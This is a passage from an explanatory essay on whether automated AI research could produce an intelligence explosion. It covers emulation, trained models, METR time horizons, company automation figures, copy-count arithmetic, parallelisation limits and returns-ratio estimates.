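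Recording may be a harder limit than mapping. A preserved brain can be scanned years later, but recording must be done in a living animal without damaging it, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect full recordings of mammalian brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. The plan depends on whether rules found in flies and fish also apply to people. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as likely a few decades away.

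### Abilities that nobody wrote down

Machine learning doesn't require knowledge of the brain's anatomy. A language model starts as a network with random parameters. During training, it predicts the next token in a text, and the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then have the model attempt problems in mathematics and programming, check the answers automatically, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. They choose the network's design, the data and the scoring, but they don't write rules for grammar or for finding bugs.

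A trained network can work in a way very different from anything its programmers had in mind. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They gave it 30 percent of the possible sums, and it learned to do the others as well. When they analyzed the trained network, they found that it converted the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them using trigonometric identities. Nobody had programmed or expected this method. The researchers could explain how the network added only after it had learned to do so, and the explanation took a lot of work even though the network had a single layer.

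This is direct evidence against Allen and Greaves's claim that scientific understanding has to come before the software, but it does not show that training can produce every ability. Training a program to do research provides much less feedback than training it to do arithmetic, because a sum can be checked instantly, while the value of a research idea may take years to become clear.

### How much AI research machines can do

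Cunningham and colleagues consider research automatable when AI can improve the technology on its own at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost. The evidence from 2026 shows rapid progress towards this standard but does not show that any system has reached it.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

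The highest estimates are unreliable. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it can't measure beyond 16 hours with its current tasks. When a model completes almost everything in the set, only a handful of the longest tasks help to locate the 50 percent point, and one more success or failure can shift the estimate by hours. The estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted, and a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even an accurate figure would be an incomplete guide to research ability, because the tasks have clear goals and measures of success. If a model fails half of its two-day tasks, someone also has to check its work to find the failures.

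AI companies can observe real research, but they are judging their own products. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this R&D Automation Index, so the score could be too high if they overrate Claude's contribution. Claude's share of the programming is much higher. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, so much of that code presumably went into projects that people led.

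OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This claim also rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can still save a lot of time, but it does not do research independently.

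Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one of the cases with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

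Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the result fits the companies' own figures, in which machines do much of the engineering while people choose most of the questions and decide which answers are good enough.

### What trained systems lack

Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" as a reason human labour could remain a bottleneck. Taste here means judging which questions are worth pursuing, which surprising results are probably errors, and when to abandon an approach. It is hard to train because feedback is slow and ambiguous. A researcher might make only a few dozen major choices of direction in a career, and seldom finds out what the alternatives would have produced.

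Another missing ability is continual learning, or learning from experience on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use its context, the text it is currently working with, but it doesn't carry that experience over to its next project unless somebody saves notes or trains it again. Further training on new material can also damage what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, named continual learning as a major gap and put artificial general intelligence about a decade away.

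Continual learning would help a machine researcher, since much of a scientist's skill comes from months of working on the same problem. But it may not be essential. An agent can keep a written record of its experiments and read it before starting the next one, and developers can use the records to train a new model every few months. Both are poor substitutes for memory when the important lesson is hard to put into words. If they work well enough, the lack of continual learning will slow machine research but not prevent it.

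### Improving a copied brain or a trained system

Either route could produce a machine researcher without leading to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument also requires the method to be extendible, meaning easy to improve. Researchers can't tell how to make a copied brain smarter just by inspecting it, and the same is true of a network that nobody understands.

The objection is serious for emulation. Neither better scans nor faster hardware would make a faithful copy more intelligent, so somebody would have to change it, which may be much harder than correcting a fault. Minnick and colleagues knew that their simulated fly responded too strongly to odours because other scientists had measured how many neurons respond in a real fly, but no comparable measurements exist for a brain more intelligent than a human's.

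An emulation would, however, make experiments far easier. Researchers could observe every neuron, alter any connection, undo the change and try again. Shiu and colleagues have already done similar experiments with their fly model, stimulating and silencing each of 200 neurons in turn. They found 47 that were enough to trigger feeding, and the response to sugar also seemed to depend on 14 of these. Researchers could search a human emulation for helpful changes in the same way, without a theory of why they worked. The search might be slow, since most changes to a working brain would probably do harm, and each promising one would need long tests of reasoning and memory. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to produce predictive models of brain circuits and to change what counts as understanding a brain. A model that accurately predicted the effects of each change could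 narrow the search even if nobody understood how the model worked.

Emulated researchers could also work on machine learning instead of improving their own brains, and any intelligence explosion could then proceed through trained systems. In that case, emulation only has to supply competent researchers, and it matters much less whether the emulations are extendible.

The objection is weaker for machine learning. Engineers usually make improvements by changing the design, the data or the training method, training a new network and comparing the results. They rarely edit what a trained network has learned. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold without anyone having a full explanation of what goes on inside these networks. Training can also take a network beyond human ability when a program can score the results. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by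 playing against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

AI research is only partly like Go. Engineers can score a new algorithm by training a small model and measuring how quickly it learns, although the algorithm's advantage may disappear in a larger model. They have no quick way to test whether a line of research will produce useful results in two years. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI will improve rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, and that this will hold back the whole process. Machine learning is therefore easiest to extend where developers can measure what they want, and research taste is one of the hardest abilities to measure.

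## Copying machine researchers and running them faster

A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the next one takes just as long. A machine researcher might be very expensive to train, but developers pay for the training only once. They can then copy its parameters, and each copy needs only the compute to run it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a formula for the size of this workforce:

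number of copies = A × K ÷ c

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the available inference compute, and c is the compute that one copy needs when A equals 1. If better algorithms double A, twice as many copies can run on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu add the copies to the number of human researchers because they assume each copy can fully replace a human researcher.

### How many copies a training cluster could run

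Suppose that a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, took 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster delivered about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the finished model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOPs per parameter, a copy producing 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Ideally, the same cluster could run

5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 2.9 million copies.

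One copy would use about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, roughly a millionth of what the training took.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar claim in a passage that *Counting AGIs* quotes. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could also run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The developer would already have the chips, which is one form of hardware overhang.

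The ideal count is too high, because chips do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train it. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch every parameter it uses from memory. During training, it can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once. A copy that is writing produces one token at a time, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. At one byte per parameter, a single copy producing 100 tokens a second needs to fetch 10 terabytes a second. Three H100s can fetch about that much, but the copy would use less than 1 percent of their arithmetic capacity.

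Operators reduce the waste by running copies in batches, so that each parameter fetched serves many copies. But each copy has its own context, which the chips must store and fetch separately, so memory limits batch size. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running models achieve only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed.

The table shows these limits applied to the example, assuming that training used 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. The cluster is then equivalent to about 145,000 H100s.

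| How the cluster runs the model | Copies at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| At 40% of peak speed, as in training | 2.9 million |
| At 30% of peak speed | 2.2 million |
| At 5% of peak speed | 360,000 |
| Without batches, so that every copy fetches its own parameters | 50,000 |

The number of copies could grow quickly from any of these starting points. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the population of AI systems at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, with 2.5-fold coming from more chips and tenfold from running the systems more efficiently. At that rate, 50,000 copies would become 2.9 million in about 15 months.

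The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices, which fell 500-fold in less than three years for models that matched GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge. Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or chips get cheaper, so the calculation may count some hardware progress twice. Prices have kept falling, by about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The same page gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models.

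### From tokens to research

A token rate measures how fast a model produces text, not how fast it makes discoveries. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or just over 8 a second. By this standard, a copy producing 100 tokens a second thinks 12 times as fast as a person.

But models often need more tokens than people do. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, generating them takes 17 minutes to 2.8 hours. The copy that seemed 12 times as fast as a person may therefore be less than 4 times as fast, or may take nearly 3 times as long. It can work around the clock, which roughly triples its output per day, but it has to wait for programs and experiments to finish.

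Epoch AI used both comparisons to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in 2025. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, which amounts to 80 million workers at human thinking speed, or 2.4 million to 24 million at the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate for a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

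The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. But GPT-5 was much cheaper than a person on those tasks. An hour of a software engineer's work might cost $50 to $100, while the tokens for the same task cost $1 to $10.

### More copies, faster copies and better copies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human ability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that greatly outperforms any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much more intelligent, so it may solve problems that no number of people could solve in any amount of time. Bostrom thinks each could eventually build the others, because all three could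 do the necessary research.

The same hardware can run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies quickly. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked through an example for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, using 1,000 large, hypothetical inference chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters. With one instance of the model on each chip and 440 copies in each batch, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. With each instance spread over ten chips and ten copies in each batch, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

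Each copy in the fast arrangement is 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the total output is about 15 times smaller. The fast arrangement is worthwhile only for work that can't be divided among copies, such as a long argument in which each step depends on the one before. Dean guessed that in early 2027 a leading company would compromise by running about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. He made that forecast in April 2025, and it depends on a scenario in which AI takes over research very quickly.

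A developer can also use compute to make machine researchers more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fewer, more intelligent systems would often achieve more than a larger number of existing ones. It notes that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. This suggests that small improvements in ability can be very valuable, although some of the difference in productivity may come from luck, reputation and better-equipped laboratories.

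### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of discoveries if the new researchers discover the same things as the existing ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by making the rate of progress proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. If λ is 1, a hundredfold increase in effort makes progress 100 times as fast. If λ is 0.8, progress is about 40 times as fast, and if λ is 0.5, it is 10 times as fast.

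Even a low λ implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that a field can use only so much research effort at once, and that better tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work raise this limit. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory in parallel and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

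If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If they improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that past growth rates alone aren't enough to predict when. Researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises.

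Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that a model solves 1 percent of a set of hard problems, and that researchers can easily recognise a correct solution. If every attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 copies solves a given problem is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But if every copy solves only the same 1 percent of the problems, 100 copies solve no more than one does.

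Real systems fall between these extremes. Random choices during writing make copies differ, but the copies share the same training and therefore many of the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working alongside Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Developers could train copies on different material or give them different experience, and Trammell expects that teams of AI systems will eventually think more diversely than human teams.

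Copies also have to keep track of one another's work. The number of pairs rises from 45 among ten researchers to 499,500 among 1,000. If each of 30,000 copies wrote a 500-token summary every day, reading them all would take 15 million tokens, more than most models can hold in their context. A hierarchy of managers would reduce the reading, but each layer of summaries might omit details that others needed. But new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell therefore thinks that replacing human researchers with machines could greatly raise the number that can usefully work together, though not without limit.

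### Work that has to happen in sequence

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program, also applies to research. If a fraction s of a project has to happen in sequence, and n workers divide the rest perfectly, the project goes

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

times as fast. Suppose that one researcher needs 100 days for a project, with 90 days of reading, planning and programming and 10 days of waiting for a training run.

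| Workers | Days of research work | Days of training | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1× |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3× |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2× |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 | 9.9× |

Going from one worker to ten saves 81 days, but going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than one day. Replacing the researcher with a single copy that thinks 1,000 times as fast would give the same result as the last row, because the training run would still take 10 days.

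With enough chips, the 1,000 workers could run many such projects at once and finish far more of them in a year. This helps when the projects are independent. In an intelligence explosion, however, each generation of machines helps to build the next, so the 10 days recur with every generation.

People can also limit the speedup. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes 10 percent of the original development time and only people can do it, software development can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly Claude writes the code.

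### Many students or one outstanding researcher

Counting copies of machine researchers assumes that research labour adds up. Tadepalli (2026) objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. In Tadepalli's own model, AI systems can do some research tasks but not others, so adding copies eventually stops helping because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

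The objection is strongest for research that depends on judgement. A thousand students could propose a thousand changes to a training method, and one of them might be excellent, but somebody has to recognise it. When researchers can quickly find the best proposal by experiment, having many students is a better substitute for talent, provided they don't all propose the same things.

The economist Robin Hanson avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that employers copy the best workers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy of "ems", emulations of particular human brains. An employer who could copy Radford would have no reason to hire a crowd of students. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Employers could train one em for a job and then copy it thousands of times. They could also create a copy for a task of a few hours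 and then end or retire it.

In an ordinary economy, investors can add machines quickly but not skilled workers, so each new machine has fewer workers to run it. In Hanson's economy, factories can produce the computers that run ems as quickly as other machines, so labour and capital grow together. Even if ems are no more intelligent than the people they copy, competition among them pushes wages down towards the cost of running them, and Hanson estimates that the economy might double about once a month.

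Hanson's argument works as a reply to Tadepalli only if developers have an outstanding researcher to copy. Nobody can yet emulate a mouse's brain, let alone that of a researcher like Radford. The trained systems that developers can copy today still seem to lack research taste, and making a million copies would not supply it. If developers trained a system that had it, they could copy that ability as easily as any other. A thousand copies of Radford might still pursue many of the same ideas, so duplicated work would limit Hanson's economy as well.

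Running copies also takes chips away from experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory short of experimental compute should run no copies unless they have better ideas than its best human researchers. This is too strong, since copies could also save compute by finding bugs or designing smaller experiments. Still, a shortage of experimental compute could lead a laboratory to run far fewer copies than its chips could support. Dean forecasts that in late 2027 a leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 6 percent to run AI researchers.

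### Large groups of agents in use

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These agents made more than a billion decisions during the month. If they all ran continuously, each made a decision about every 80 seconds.

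These agents are not equivalent to 30,000 independent researchers, because Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" work on Anthropic's scale when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least the level below, at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

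The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who analysed OpenAI's figures, writes that a top researcher there now directs about four agents in parallel. He also writes that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute yielded only three times as many hours of work. This is weak evidence of sharply diminishing returns, because hours of work are a poor measure of research progress. An agent might use the extra compute to do an hour's work better.

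Neither company's figures show how much more 30,000 agents discover than 3,000 would. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

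## Whether each improvement pays for the next

A million machine researchers would speed up progress, but they would not necessarily make it keep speeding up. For that, each improvement has to add more than enough research ability to produce the next. Chalmers's proportionality thesis addresses this condition. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers's later wording, in which a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns, because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't much better at design.

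Yudkowsky treats the problem as one of investment. Developers invest cognitive work in faster computers, larger systems or better algorithms, and get back systems that can do more cognitive work. He compares the return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows.

Whether a process sustains itself is a separate question from how fast it grows. In Enrico Fermi's first working pile, in 1942, k (the average number of further fissions each fission caused) was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because some neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

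Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI behaves like uranium. He uses the number to separate three views:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most problems need exponentially more work for each further gain, so the gain grows only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 6.908 units, reinvesting that gain raises it only to 6.915.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI gradually raises the growth rate as it takes over more of the work.
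- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and a system can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favours the third view, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. He admits that this argument is heavily simplified. It is also based on natural selection acting on brains, and the rate at which further gains get harder may be very different for engineers working on software.

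### The case from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. His example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. He argues that such claims need unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often slows down. A well-known 1960 model of world population predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

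This is a good objection to confident claims that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen in the looser sense, which allows for a ceiling.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on that research.

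Bostrom assumed that AI systems would get easier to improve as they became more powerful. Thorstad replies, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear, even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially. He also argued that a mind depends on its surroundings, so a machine with a better "brain" would still be limited by the tools and knowledge of its civilisation.

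Yudkowsky replied to the argument from science in a 2013 paper. Agriculture, science and computers all brought large returns, but people could not use those returns to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their mental algorithms. A machine could reinvest in all three. The history of science therefore shows how fast research gets harder, but not what happens when its results also improve the researchers. Chollet's finding of linear progress also depends on how progress is measured.

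His point about surroundings is harder to answer. A machine researcher needs experiments as well as intelligence, and its supply of compute determines whether it can run enough of them.

### The standard model of research progress

As with the complexity brake, rising difficulty matters only in relation to research effort. Economists compare the two with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its AI version is

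dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. The first, λ, is the same allowance for duplicated work that Whitfill and Wu make. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, making software 1 percent more efficient lowers the growth rate by 0.5 percent, so quadrupling efficiency halves the growth that the same effort produces.

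As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more of them. If machines do all of it, R is the amount of AI labour, or A × K, where K is inference compute. With K fixed, the growth rate becomes

g = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Greater efficiency now increases AI labour, which raises growth, but it also uses up easy ideas, which lowers growth. The growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

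The returns ratio r is λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, so his values aren't comparable.) Researchers can often estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

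When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. This resembles Chalmers's example in which every machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, if each round takes the same amount of time. If the rounds don't get shorter, the percentage gain must increase at least slightly from one round to the next for the growth rate to rise.

### Two worked cases

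Suppose machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and β is 0.5.

If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52. The greater difficulty divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The net effect is 2^0.1, or 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

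6 ÷ (1 − 2^(−0.1)) ≈ 90 months.

If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 7 percent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing down but never stops. The table also includes the case where λ is 0.5 and r is 1.

| Doublings of efficiency | Total gain | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4× | 11.6 | 12 | 12.4 |
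| 5 | 32× | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 45 | 60 | 84 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 67 | 120 | 251 |
| 30 | about 1 billion× | 78 | 180 | 585 |

After two doublings, the accelerating and slowing cases are less than a month apart. To distinguish them using a year of data, researchers would need to measure efficiency far more precisely than they now can. A thousandfold gain takes less than four years in the accelerating case and seven in the slowing case, so even the latter could be very disruptive.

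Real progress would depart from the first case well before month 90, because algorithms have limits and no doubling can take less time than building and testing a new system. The model also assumes that AI labour is the only input that matters, although a shortage of experimental compute could weaken the feedback loop.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Thorstad's figure for chips comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers, then divided each technology's growth rate by that number. For chips, the growth rate stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers it required rose 18-fold.

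The same figures give a returns ratio, r, well above 1. A technology that doubles every two years doubles about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is only about 4.2 doublings, so r is about 5. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but if every doubling in chip density had also doubled research effort, that effort would have grown more than fast enough to sustain the pace. Effort grew more slowly because people designed the chips, and increasing the number of transistors did not increase the number of engineers in proportion. The example shows that falling research productivity is compatible with accelerating growth, but it isn't evidence that chips or software will behave this way.

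Estimates for software are lower. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho fitted research models to data from several fields in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and obtained an r of 0.83 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson's 2025 report compared how fast several kinds of software had improved with how fast research inputs had grown, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also at Forethought, based their estimate on computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for vision and language models in an Epoch AI essay the same year.

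Tadepalli collected these results for comparison:

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

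Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them cover the same field and several of the researchers have worked together. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an intelligence explosion. Recent data for that estimate are also the hardest to get, since AI companies now publish little about how they train their models.

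### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

The returns ratio is only as reliable as the two growth rates used to calculate it, and researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms are improving. Tadepalli estimates that the number of research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The last column of the table shows the value of r that each published rate of efficiency growth would imply if research effort had also grown 2.4-fold a year.

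| What the estimate measures | Efficiency growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage of developing a model | 10× | 2.7 |
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, excluding better hardware | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Compute needed for a fixed accuracy at recognising images | 2.5× | 1.1 |
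| Only those training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's tenfold figure also includes later stages of training. Estimates for running a model rely on prices, which fall for many reasons. Before adjustment, the price of a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Better chips explain some of this drop. Developers also use extra compute in training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model to imitate a larger one. This shifts cost from running the model to training it and may not reduce the total.

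The lowest figure comes from a more fundamental problem, which is that some software improvements save much compute only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a 2,700-fold gain, and changes that don't depend on scale contributed only a 2.6-fold gain. A scale-dependent change might save almost nothing on a small model and nine-tenths of the compute on a very large one. Researchers then record the saving as better software, even though it appeared only because the company had bought more chips.

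If this pattern is built into the technology, a software intelligence explosion is much less likely. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough compute to use them. They also suggest a more optimistic reading, in which companies expected to have far more compute every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that would help only at the scale they already had. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for those algorithms instead, and we can't tell from past data how many they would find.

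The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Better filtering may be a one-time gain, but developers can probably keep improving the practice problems they use in later training, and AI systems could help write them.

The result also depends on how research effort is measured. Counting experimental compute as well as staff raises the growth of research inputs from about 2.4-fold to as much as 3.2-fold a year. On Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency growth, this lowers r from 1.07 to 0.80, which switches the model from acceleration to slowdown. The data can't yet settle which measure is right, because they don't show how much of the past gain came from people and how much from the compute available for experiments.

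### Better machines and more tasks

All these estimates of r apply when machines do all AI research. Tadepalli's October 2026 model covers the earlier period, when people still do some of it. The model separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do, from progress in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do. An intelligence explosion requires a returns ratio above 1 for each.

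Efficiency alone isn't enough because research tasks depend on one another. In the model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise total research to no more than

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone. Here σ measures how easily one task can make up for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about 6 times. At 90 percent it is about 370 times. Progress therefore stalls unless the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

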